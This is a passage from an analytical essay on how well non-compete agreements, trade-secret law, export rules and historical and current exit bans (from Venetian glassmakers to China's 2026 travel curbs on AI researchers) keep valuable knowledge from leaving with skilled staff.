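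PepsiCo compared itself to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team "playbook in hand", according to *Locating Inevitable Disclosure's Place in Trade Secret Analysis*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. The court kept Redmond out of the job until May 1995. PepsiCo had to prove only that the new job would inevitably lead him to rely on its secrets, not that he had misused any, according to *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) by the law firm Seyfarth. The judges thought he would need an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" to avoid doing so.

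The inevitable disclosure doctrine is the law's most direct response to secrets held in memory. In 1911 a New York court remarked that it could not make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory". Courts that accept the doctrine delay the employee's new job instead.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't let a judge block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. It also leaves each state free to reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, as the law blog Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018) notes. Many states besides California have rejected it.

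### Michigan's accidental change of law

Engineers in Silicon Valley change jobs often, and California courts won't enforce non-competes. That doesn't prove the law is the cause, because engineers may move just as readily wherever there are many good jobs nearby. Researchers have therefore looked for places where the law changed for reasons unrelated to the job market.

Michigan is the best-known example. A 1905 statute made non-competes void there until March 1985, when an antitrust reform repealed it along with several other laws. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found that more than 20 pages of legislative analysis of the reform never mentioned non-competes. A Michigan lawyer told them, "We backed our way into it." Employers could now enforce contracts that had been void, and legal journals soon reported the change.

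Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who, before Michigan's reform, had patented in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They inferred a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. They then compared the change in the rate of moves in Michigan with the change in the other states. Suppose the yearly rate rose from 10% to 11% in Michigan and from 10% to 12% in the other states. Michigan's rate would then be about 8% lower than it would have been without the reform, even though it had risen.

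Marx and Fleming put the relative fall in mobility at 8.1%. The 2008 draft of the study gave 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The fall was larger among inventors who worked in a narrow technical field or built heavily on their own employer's patents, which probably describes many AI researchers.

Neither estimate suggests that non-competes would prevent most departures. If 300 people would otherwise leave a laboratory each year, a fall of 8.1% would keep 24 of them. The effect on people who signed must be larger, because the study included inventors who hadn't. If half had signed, as a later survey of engineers suggests, and only they changed their behaviour, the fall among them would be about 16%. A laboratory that made everyone sign would then keep about 49 of the 300.

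The main threat to this inference is that the car industry's troubles might have affected how often people in Michigan changed jobs. When Marx and colleagues adjusted for the car industry, the effect became stronger, because inventors at Michigan's car companies had started to move more. Another worry is that California was one of the comparison states, and its fast-growing computer industry could have raised mobility there for reasons unrelated to contracts. They also adjusted for broad fields of technology, which should remove some of this bias but perhaps not all.

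Non-competes seem to work largely through fear. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry, though none of those who left had been sued. Clemens Mueller estimates that 1.5 in every 100 inventors a year get around their non-competes by moving to employers in more distant markets, where they are less productive. Their old employers may be satisfied, since the secrets are of little use in those markets, but much of the inventors' expertise is of little use there too.

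### Inventors who left the state

An inventor can also move to a state that won't enforce her contract. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) used the Michigan reform again in *Regional disadvantage?* and found that it pushed inventors towards such states. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more influence.

People had other reasons to leave Michigan in those years, including the decline of its car industry and the rise of Silicon Valley. Marx and Fleming describe several checks on an earlier version of the work. The result held when the researchers adjusted for car patents and when they excluded moves to California. It did not appear among people who moved to another state but kept the same employer, whom a non-compete wouldn't affect. It also disappeared when the researchers pretended the reform had taken place in Ohio or Pennsylvania. If people had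 been leaving the industrial Midwest in general, at least one of these tests would probably have shown it.

A non-compete may therefore drive away the people an AI company most wants to keep. The best researchers can choose among employers in several states and countries, and some may refuse to sign. Many engineers never get the chance to refuse, because employers often present the contract late. In the survey of engineers, barely three in ten had heard about the non-compete when they received the job offer, and nearly half saw it only on or after their first day.

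### Whether restrictions reduce invention

Economic theory doesn't clearly predict whether limiting moves between employers helps or hurts innovation. A company may invest more in research if it knows that its staff can't take the results to a competitor. But people who change jobs also spread ideas, and someone who can't leave has less reason to impress other employers.

In *Trade secrets and innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) followed 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003 and compared those in states whose courts accepted the inevitable-disclosure doctrine with those elsewhere. Two to four years after a state accepted the doctrine, inventors' patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 4 to 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. When the researchers compared only Illinois, where PepsiCo brought its case, with seven other Midwestern states,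 the fall was about 7%. The effect was no longer statistically clear after five years, though by then only half as many inventors remained in the sample.

Patents could fall even if companies kept inventing as much as before. A patent requires the company to publish how the invention works, so a company has less reason to patent when courts protect secrets better. Contigiani and colleagues accept that this explains part of the fall, but they attribute much of the rest to inventors who put in less effort once good work was less likely to win them an outside offer.

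In a larger study, *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) scored how easily employers could enforce non-competes in every state from 1991 to 2014. In 2002, for instance, a court ruled that, under Virginia law, merely keeping someone in her job was not adequate payment for a non-compete she signed after starting. Virginia's score on that question fell from 8 out of 10 to 3. Of the 73 changes in all, about 90% came from court decisions, which are less likely than new statutes to reflect lobbying or the state of the economy.

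Johnson and colleagues compared states whose law changed with 11 states whose law did not. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce by an average amount, its patents, again weighted by citations, fell by 16 to 18%, and the drop grew over ten years. Inventors moving to other states don't fully explain the drop, because patenting fell nationwide in technologies that were concentrated in the stricter states.

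The study also supports the argument for restrictions, since stricter enforcement of non-competes led publicly traded companies to spend 10.4% more on research and development, relative to their assets. But their patents fell by more than a quarter. The investment finding is less certain than the patent finding, because an earlier study by the economist Mark Garmaise, which used fewer legal changes, found that companies spent less on research where courts enforced non-competes.

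Johnson and colleagues tested whether companies were simply keeping more secrets. Makers of drugs and medical devices patent almost everything, because rivals can take a product apart and copy it. Patenting by these makers also fell, although the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.08). Companies were also no more likely to mention valuable trade secrets in their annual reports. This second test is not very sensitive, because about 87% of the reports already mentioned such secrets, and a company that doubled the number it kept would have looked the same in the data.

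One of the three economists works for the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that tried to ban non-competes. But Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, used a different source to identify the legal changes and also found that innovation fell. The fall was largest for the most novel patents. They think innovation probably fell because less knowledge passes between companies.

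The studies disagree on whether limiting moves between employers reduces the flow of ideas to inventors. Contigiani and colleagues found no evidence that the inventors they studied had suffered from a reduced flow. Johnson and colleagues did find signs of one for non-competes. Patents that cited another American company's work fell twice as much as patents that didn't.

That last result is the closest these studies come to measuring leakage. If knowledge spreads more slowly between companies, an employer's secrets are probably safer. Economists count this slowdown as a harm of non-competes, but it is close to what an employer wants from them. Non-competes help a company keep its own staff but also make it harder to hire from rivals. The Michigan lawyer Louis Rabaut said that employers there had liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" until they noticed they had also lost a "hiring sword".

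These results apply only loosely to AI companies. The main estimates of Johnson and colleagues leave out California and Washington, where much of the American AI industry is, because patenting there grew faster in the 1990s than in any comparison state. Including them made the estimated loss, if anything, larger. The data also leave out training methods that companies never patent. All the studies measure the effects of statewide changes in the law. A single company that adopted non-competes would annoy its staff, but it could still hire freely from other companies.

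### Which AI staff an employer can hold

California law voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession", and the state's courts have refused to let employers avoid this by writing another state's law into the contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, so they have to rely on non-disclosure agreements, pay and loyalty.

British courts enforce non-competes if the terms are reasonable, and garden leave is an established practice. Google can therefore delay researchers who leave its AI laboratory DeepMind in London in ways that it can't in California.

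The Federal Trade Commission's *Non-Compete Clause Rule* (2024) would have extended something like California's position to the whole United States. It would have banned new non-competes and made most existing ones unenforceable, though senior executives would have stayed bound by their existing ones. Narea reports in *The Regulatory Review* that this exception covered people who earned more than $151,164 a year and held policy-making positions. Most AI researchers earn well over that amount, but those with no say in company policy would still have been released from their non-competes.

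The rule never took effect, so the states still decide whether employers can limit workers' moves to other employers. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in August 2024, ruling that the commission lacked the authority to issue it. In September 2025, after a change of leadership, the commission voted 3 to 1 to drop its appeals, according to the law firm Rumberger Kirk's *Our Newest Toothless Tiger* (2025).

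Even an enforceable non-compete may not stop a rich rival. The telecoms company Nortel once paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive it wanted as chief executive. Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google in 2006 and stayed out of work for a year before starting there. An AI company that thinks a researcher is worth many millions can likewise pay for a release or wait out the year.

### How long a delay has to last

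A delay protects an insight only while it is still valuable. Suppose again that a secret method cuts the computing power a company needs to a third, and that the rest of the field catches up by other means. This table shows the advantage that remains when a departing researcher is allowed to start work at a rival, using the low, middle and best-guess rates of progress from the opening section.

| Length of delay | Field improves twofold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
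| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 1.7 times | None |
| 12 months | 1.5 times | None | None |
| 24 months | None | None | None |

On these assumptions, a typical term of one or two years is long enough in most cases, and at the fastest rate it is longer than necessary. A delay that ends before the secret has lost its value is still more useful than it appears from the table, because the rival misses the months when the secret is worth most. If an advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over a year, a six-month delay denies the rival three-quarters of its total value.

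The calculation assumes that the researcher's knowledge was new on the day she left, but much of it will be older and will lose its value sooner. It also assumes that rivals can reach the same efficiency on their own, which may not be true of a method nobody else has thought of trying.

Analysts also make indirect estimates of how long secrets stay valuable, based on how many months open models, which anyone can download, take to match the test results of the best closed ones. They argue that a closed model's secrets can't stay valuable for much longer than that. But a test result reflects hundreds of methods together with the chips and data behind the model, so a single insight could stay valuable for much longer than the gap or for only a few weeks. The open model's developers may also have reached the same score without learning the closed model's methods, either by finding a different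 approach or by training on the closed model's answers.

The timing is also unreliable, because a company may use a method for months before it releases the model, and comparisons that start at the release date leave those months out. The measured gap also reflects any leaks through people who changed jobs. If those leaks stopped, the gap might widen, so it can't be used to estimate how long a well-kept secret would last.

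A delay also affects insights and skill differently. An insight goes out of date while the researcher waits, but she can pass it on without taking a new job. A non-compete keeps her skill from a rival for the year, but much of it will still be useful afterwards, though she may lose some through lack of practice. The delay gives the old employer time to train someone else before it loses its advantage.

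### Government rules on whom people may work for

Governments can restrict employment without any contract. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A chip company may therefore need a licence before it lets an engineer from China work on certain designs or manufacturing methods. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or to published research.

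Deemed-export rules have one advantage over a non-compete because they apply before the engineer learns anything, but they share the weaknesses of other controls based on nationality.

Export rules that the US government issued in October 2022 also require US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. The requirement applies even if they live abroad, use no American equipment and disclose no secrets. An American engineer at such a factory has to get a licence, change to other work or resign.

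This rule deals with skill better than a non-compete does, because it has no end date and doesn't require anyone to identify a secret. But it can't recover what the engineer has already taught her colleagues, and the factory may replace her with someone equally experienced from a country without such a rule. She may still live and travel where she likes, but if her career is in China, the rule gives her a reason to stay out of the United States for good, much as Michigan's reform gave inventors a reason to leave.

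## Historical cases of forbidding skilled people to leave

Some governments have gone further than licensing and forbidden skilled people to leave. An exit restriction is any state or employer rule that limits a person's freedom to leave a country, ranging from a permission requirement to a full ban. States used such rules for centuries before China applied them to AI staff. Judging how well they worked requires knowing whether people left anyway, whether their knowledge left, how long the rules delayed its departure, and what drawbacks the rules had.

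### Glass, porcelain and spinning machines

Venice moved its glass furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291 and forbade the glassmakers to take their craft abroad. The masters seem to have wanted such a rule themselves. According to a manufacturer's catalogue from Viva Interiors, they asked the government in 1295 to permanently banish any colleague who went abroad to teach the craft. Those who stayed had an interest in this because any emigrant might create a foreign competitor.

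Venice also gave glassmakers reasons to stay. CNN's *Murano* reports that in the fourteenth century they could carry swords in public and marry their daughters into the nobility, and they were immune from prosecution. As foreign competition grew, Venice increased the rewards and the penalties, according to venetian-glass.info.

Glassmakers left Venice despite the ban. Murano's workshops perfected cristallo, an unusually clear glass, in the mid-fifteenth century. About a century later, workshops in Antwerp were making glass in the Venetian style, and in 1575 Elizabeth I gave the Venetian Jacopo Verzelini a monopoly on making it in England. In the 1660s Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert lured mirror makers from Murano to France, where they trained French apprentices. Rau Antiques' *The Unexpected History of Venetian Glass* says Venice imprisoned the defectors' families and sent assassins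 to poison them, but an antiques dealer's retelling is weak evidence.

The ban may explain little of the century-long delay, because much of glassmaking is tacit skill, and an emigrant needed a furnace, pure ingredients and trained assistants before he could use it. It is also unclear how much the ban harmed Venice. The craft may have kept improving despite being so protected. Trivellato's *Guilds, Technology, and Economic Change in Early Modern Venice* questions the old belief that guilds were hostile to new technology.

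Meissen porcelain is a better test because its secret was new and had a clear starting date. Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, held the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger captive, at first hoping he would make gold. By about 1708 Böttger had worked out how to make hard white porcelain, which Europeans had until then had to import from Asia. Augustus opened a factory in the castle at Meissen in 1710, confined the people who knew the recipe, and had it divided so that one man knew the paste and another the glaze.

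In 1717 Claudius du Paquier, an official in Vienna, recruited the Meissen enameller Christoph Conrad Hunger, who claimed to know the porcelain recipe. Hunger knew only part of it, and his attempts failed. Vienna succeeded in 1719, after Samuel Stölzel arrived from Meissen with practical knowledge of the paste and the kilns. Confining workers and dividing the knowledge among them therefore protected the secret for roughly a decade, and the division probably accounts for the last two years. Saxony also gained from a skilled worker's move in 1720, when Stölzel returned to Meissen with Johann Gregorius Höroldt, a young painter from Vienna whose decoration made Meissen famous.

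In 1719 the British Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or other rival countries and set penalties for anyone who tried to entice them. It was worried mainly about iron founders and watchmakers, and later laws covered textile workers and their machines. Recruiters continued despite these laws. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who spent several decades collecting tools and samples for the French government and persuading experienced English workmen to move to France.

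Samuel Slater is the best-known British case of technology carried in memory. He had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, and he sailed for America in 1789 without any drawings or models that port officials could have found in a search. In Rhode Island he rebuilt Richard Arkwright's spinning machines from memory, with help from local craftsmen, and had them running by the end of 1790.

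Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and American manufacturers got a working version about 20 years later. The law was only one possible reason for the delay. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region, attributes the timing to market forces, technical constraints, and efforts to encourage or discourage the transfer.

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses Board of Trade records to study Britain's restrictions on the emigration of artisans and the export of machines from 1780 to 1843. Jeremy found that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, even though the officials in charge were ingenious. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept restrictions on exporting machines until 1843, so for 19 years a mechanic could lawfully go abroad and build a machine that his old employer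 needed a licence to export.

Many manufacturers complained that the policy shrank their market and would push other countries to develop their own technology, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Foreign buyers often made little progress with machines or designs alone and wanted experienced people to come too. The ban on emigration was therefore well targeted, but it was the harder of the two bans to enforce.

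### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen (then spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in the United States) is the most famous person whom a government kept from leaving partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He came to the United States as a student in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and went to Germany in 1945 as a temporary colonel to question German rocket engineers. By 1950 he was a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

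That summer the FBI accused Qian of being a communist because of friendships and social gatherings in the late 1930s, and the government revoked his security clearance. Day writes in *A dragon in winter* that Qian, who had earlier asked only to visit his elderly parents, announced two weeks later that he was moving to China for good. Officials seized the papers he was shipping and held him for about two weeks. Immigration officials then wanted to deport him, while defence officials wanted to keep him in the country, so the government declared him deportable and forbade him to leave Los Angeles County. He lived under FBI surveillance for five years, though he could still teach at Caltech, according to the Linda Hall Library.

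Day writes that the government justified the long detention by claiming that after five years Qian would no longer know any valuable secrets. *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*, a 2026 blog post, quotes President Eisenhower as reasoning in August 1955 that anything classified Qian had known in 1950 "is by now outdated by later research". The quotation comes from a blog rather than the original document, so it needs some caution. It also gives a reason for letting Qian go, so it is weaker evidence of why officials had held him.

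State Department records give a different reason for holding Chinese scientists as a group. The Department of Justice began stopping them from leaving in late 1950 as a temporary measure. According to Drumright's *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*, a government committee recommended in 1952 that a Defense Department board decide whose training would make their departure dangerous, and 120 people detained under this procedure were still in the country in 1954. They were judged by their training, whether or not they knew any secrets. If their training was the danger, waiting five years made little sense, because an engineer who is still teaching doesn't lose his training.

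Drumright, a senior State Department official, had come to think that "very few if any" of the 120 mattered to American security. He wanted to review their cases because the detentions were making it harder to free Americans held in China. The Attorney General would cooperate only if the State Department promised to release the detainees in direct exchange for those Americans. Drumright thought this morally and legally dubious. That month, according to Dulles (1954), officials agreed to recommend a narrower test, under which the government would keep only people whose return would substantially injure American defence.

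Hoover (1955), in *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, told the American diplomat negotiating with China that by late March 1955 Qian was the only one still under such an order. The US government revoked it on 3 August, two days after the talks opened, and Qian planned to sail on 17 September. Popular accounts describe this as a prisoner exchange, since China had just freed 11 captured American airmen. UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024) quotes the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai as saying, "We had won back Qian Xuesen. That alone made the talks worthwhile." Hoover's official line was that any Chinese citizen could leave whenever he chose, but the timing makes a bargain likely.

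Later stories accused Qian of stealing American missile designs. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that he had worked on the Titan, an intercontinental missile, and that the allegations of spying were "presumed to be true". But the Air Force did not award the first Titan contract until October 1955, the month after he left. The committee had repeated an intelligence agency's mistake. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* (Aftergood, 2008) reports that the Titan claim appears in a declassified intelligence briefing from 1998. Day had wrongly suspected the committee's staff of inventing it. Qian's biographer, Iris Chang, found no convincing evidence that he was a spy or a communist, and the papers he tried to ship in 1950 were his unclassified library.

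In China, Qian took charge of developing ballistic missiles. The country had no missile programme when he arrived, so he began by teaching students basic aeronautical engineering. Day argues that the Americans failed to see that "the man himself was far more important than the information he knew". This fits the evidence on tacit knowledge. The secrets Qian knew in 1950 may have been worthless five years later, but he could still train engineers and decide what they should build.

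It is hard to say how much the detention delayed China. Qian arrived five years later than he had planned, but in 1950 China was just emerging from a civil war and about to fight in Korea, so it might not have started a missile programme then even with his help. Soviet engineers also helped the programme later, so the credit is not all his. The loss to the United States is clearer, because it went without his defence research for five years and then lost him to China. Dan Kimball, the Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Most of that loss probably came from the accusation, since Qian had shown no wish to move to China permanently before the FBI arrived.

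### The Chinese scientists nobody remembers

Most of the people affected by the American policy never went to China, although Qian's fame makes the policy look like a complete failure. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy estimated that about 150 people were temporarily detained after 1951. The government lifted the orders in 1955, but only 39 of them (26%) had chosen to leave by the end of the year before the committee's report.

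The ban therefore seems to have covered about 111 people who did not want to leave anyway. Some may have changed their minds while they waited, as they found jobs or started families, in which case the ban kept them in the country by giving them time to settle. At the time, Dulles knew that 8 to 10 of the detainees had repeatedly asked for permission to leave, but did not know what the rest wanted.

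The restrictions were mild compared with Qian's. Those who could not leave the country had to report their address and occupation every three months, but could otherwise live and work where they liked. The restrictions still caused hardship. The Harvard Crimson's *The Paper Curtain* (1954) describes a petition to Eisenhower by a researcher named Huang and 25 other students. They wrote that they had never had access to classified information, and that some had not seen their wives and children for several years. Meanwhile, a spokesman for China's delegation in Geneva told a reporter that China was holding its American prisoners hostage for the Chinese students.

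### Soviet waiting periods

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to leave the country, and officials often refused one on the grounds that the applicant knew state secrets. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, first applied in 1970 and left in 1987. Alexander Lerner, a specialist in control systems, applied in 1971 and left in 1988. Slepak's knowledge of 1960s electronics can't have mattered much by 1987, so secrecy must often have been a pretext.

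People who applied to leave the Soviet Union usually lost their jobs, so the country lost the use of their skills while denying them to others. Dismissed scientists in Moscow could still talk to foreign colleagues, who came to the seminars they held in private flats. In 1996 Russia generally limited such travel restrictions to five years after a person last saw highly classified material, though a commission could extend this to ten.

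In October 1946, Soviet officials moved more than 2,000 German specialists to the Soviet Union, many of them by force. The officials often assigned those who knew sensitive information to non-secret work for a period before letting them go home, so that what they remembered would be out of date.

The waiting period worked fairly well for missiles. Helmut Gröttrup's group of rocket engineers lived on an island north-west of Moscow and drew up designs for Soviet engineers, who showed them little of their own work. Most of the group had gone home by the end of 1953. British and American intelligence officers questioned many of the returning Germans and learned the names of institutes, factories and managers, and how far the work had got by about 1950. They learned much less about the missiles the Soviet Union was building by the time of the interviews. Keeping Soviet work from the Germans probably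 did as much as the waiting period to limit what they could reveal.

The same approach failed with the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, who had helped develop a gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it very fast. Soviet officials kept him on non-secret work for about two years, then released him in 1956 without any notes. At a conference in Amsterdam the next year, he realised that Western centrifuge research was well behind what he remembered. He then rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, and enrichment plants in Europe and Pakistan used later versions.

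A waiting period makes a secret less valuable only if other people make progress in the meantime. American engineers had relied on gaseous diffusion to enrich uranium and had done little with centrifuges since the war, so Zippe's knowledge lost little of its value.

### How long the bans worked

| Case | Did the people leave? | Did the knowledge leave? | How long was the delay? | What did the ban cost? |
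| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murano glass | Some did | Yes | About a century for clear glass, perhaps mostly for other reasons | Privileges, policing and the glassmakers' freedom |
| Meissen porcelain | A few did | Yes | About ten years | The confinement of Böttger and his colleagues |
| British artisans | Many did | Yes | About 20 years for Arkwright's machines to reach America, only partly because of the law | Enforcement, lost sales and an incentive for rivals to invent |
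| Qian Xuesen | Yes, when the government let him | His skill did, but many of his secrets had aged | Up to five years | His defence work and, eventually, his loyalty |
| Other detained Chinese scientists | About a quarter did | Unknown | Up to about five years | Separated families and a diplomatic handicap |
| Soviet scientists refused visas | Many did eventually | Unknown | Often many years | Wasted careers and damage to the country's reputation |
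| German and Austrian specialists | Yes, with permission | Little about newer missiles, but much about centrifuges | Several years | The specialists' freedom and some of their useful work |

The table probably understates how well bans worked, because historians and storytellers remember escapes. If Venice kept 95 of every 100 glassmakers at home, nearly all the stories would still be about the five who left. A secret that never got out may have left no record, especially if it later became worthless. The detained Chinese scientists are the only group here with a useful count of both those who left and those who stayed, and even that count can't show how many would have left in 1951 if allowed.

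The length of time these bans delayed the spread of secrets also can't simply be applied to AI. Venice had to keep its glassmakers at home for life because a recipe for clear glass could stay valuable for generations. Many AI insights probably lose their value within a year or two, so even a short ban could be long enough. But a Murano master had to travel to teach his craft, because he taught it at a furnace, while a researcher who is forbidden to leave can explain an insight in a video call.

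### Paying people to stay

According to PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, weapons scientists became free to leave when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, just as their salaries were plummeting. Western governments could not stop the scientists from leaving, so they offered them work. The Congressional Research Service (2005) describes science centres in Moscow and Kiev that gave scientists and engineers research grants so that they would not sell their knowledge.

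Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to test whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work in rogue states. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but Russian grants made no such difference.

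Ball and Gerber conclude that Western assistance reduced the risk. This is plausible but not certain, because the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who won them may already have had friends in the West, better English and better alternatives to a job in North Korea. If money alone kept people at home, Russian grants should have helped as well, unless they were too small. Western grants may have worked partly by offering contacts and the prospect of more collaboration, which a scientist would lose by working for a hostile state.

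Scientists who consider a job may also never take it. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to earn money as traders and handymen. Some sales may have gone unnoticed, but Russia still seems to have lost much more expertise to ordinary jobs than to foreign weapons programmes. Grants can prevent that kind of loss by paying people to keep doing research, whereas an exit ban does not stop a physicist from becoming a trader in Moscow.

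Payment can fail even if it persuades nearly every scientist. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could cause damage without a mass emigration, and that the Moscow centre could not by itself stop determined espionage. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists with dangerous knowledge, grants that cut the share willing to work for a hostile state from 20% to 10% would still leave 100 willing. An exit ban would make it harder for those 100 to take jobs abroad but would not stop them from selling information at home.

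Foreign governments could also send students to the experts, who could then pass on what they knew without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem in the former Soviet states increasingly involved local institutions training foreigners rather than scientists emigrating. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

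## Current travel controls on AI and chip staff

China now requires some AI researchers and executives at private companies to get official permission before they travel abroad. It introduced these controls in steps, beginning in early 2025. The government has published a regulation on exit bans, but most of what outsiders know about the other measures comes from news reports that cite unnamed sources.

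### From advice to permission

On 1 March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials worried that these people might leak sensitive information and that American companies might acquire valuable technology. The advice was not a ban, and the evidence for it is one newspaper's report.

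Later that month, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* says this was to stop them leaving the country without approval. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* covered the story on 22 March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. Some later articles make the year unclear, such as The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, which dates the story only to "March".

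It is less clear who took the passports. The Asia Business Daily first says the Chinese government did, then says it was High-Flyer. The Decoder said it was unconfirmed whether the company or the state gave the order, and did not know how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. Many outlets repeated the story, but the coverage goes back to The Information, so it isn't independent confirmation.

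The next case involved Manus, which makes AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without constant direction. Manus started in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company for $2 billion. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* cites a Financial Times report, based on three people, that China's economic planning agency summoned the co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March 2026. According to the report, the agency questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, although nobody had charged them with anything.

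In April the government ordered the companies to undo the sale. The Financial Times reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban now that the sale was off, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, written in late November or later, calls the ban temporary but doesn't mention either founder leaving.

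The order to undo the sale is public, but the report of a travel ban relies on the Financial Times's sources. If those sources are right, the timing suggests that officials used the ban mainly to stop the founders from leaving while they decided who would own the company. The ban can't have done much to stop Manus's staff from sharing what they knew, since it reportedly covered two people and the core team was in Singapore.

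In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a much broader measure. Chinese government agencies had begun telling founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need approval. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose whom to restrict by judging each person's importance to the country, rather than only by seniority or employer. China had long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state-owned companies, but extending such controls to private firms was unusual.

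In September Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children of AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Officials considered these executives' work paramount to state security, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that departments had already notified several people, but it was unclear whether every listed person's family needed permission. A researcher allowed to attend a conference may now have to leave his family at home, which would give him a strong reason to come back.

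Both reports come from one news organisation, and China's industry ministry did not answer its questions. The list probably exists, because the reports are detailed and consistent with each other, and the controls they describe resemble those China already applied to other scientists. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on it.

### Order No. 841

The published regulation is State Council Order No. 841, which China's cabinet issued in late July 2026 and put into effect on 15 September. Article 4 sets out three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. The table is based on the Japanese translation in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on security controls.

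| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detention for illegally crossing the border or obtaining travel documents by fraud | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security or interests | Central government departments, or the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has confirmed the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
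| Breaking export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or other central government departments | Not stated |

The third ground matters most for AI and chip staff. It lets the commerce ministry stop someone from leaving the country if they have broken a rule and the ministry thinks this may endanger technological security. An engineer who sends controlled source code to a foreign company without the required licence meets the first condition. A colleague who knows the same code by heart does not meet it by booking a holiday in Japan. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, writing on Mondaq (2026), conclude that the authorities may not restrict someone solely because of their occupation or employer.

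Violations are harder to define when the technology is in somebody's head. The Han Kun lawyers advise companies to ask whether a conversation, remote access to a computer or cloud storage could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. If a conversation can, a researcher could break the rules by explaining a method on a video call. The National Law Review notes that the order doesn't define when someone is likely to endanger technological security, and that the government hasn't issued detailed rules for applying it. The words "may endanger" also mean officials don't have to show that any harm occurred.

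Article 6 requires the deciding department to tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge the ban. The department can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the third ground is about security, officials may be able to use this exception in many AI cases. The person could then learn about the ban only at the airport, and would have trouble challenging it without knowing the reasons.

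Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that the third ground sets no time limit on bans. It does not require a department to lift a ban once the technology is obsolete. In Qian Xuesen's case, by contrast, American officials reportedly argued that his secrets would be out of date after five years.

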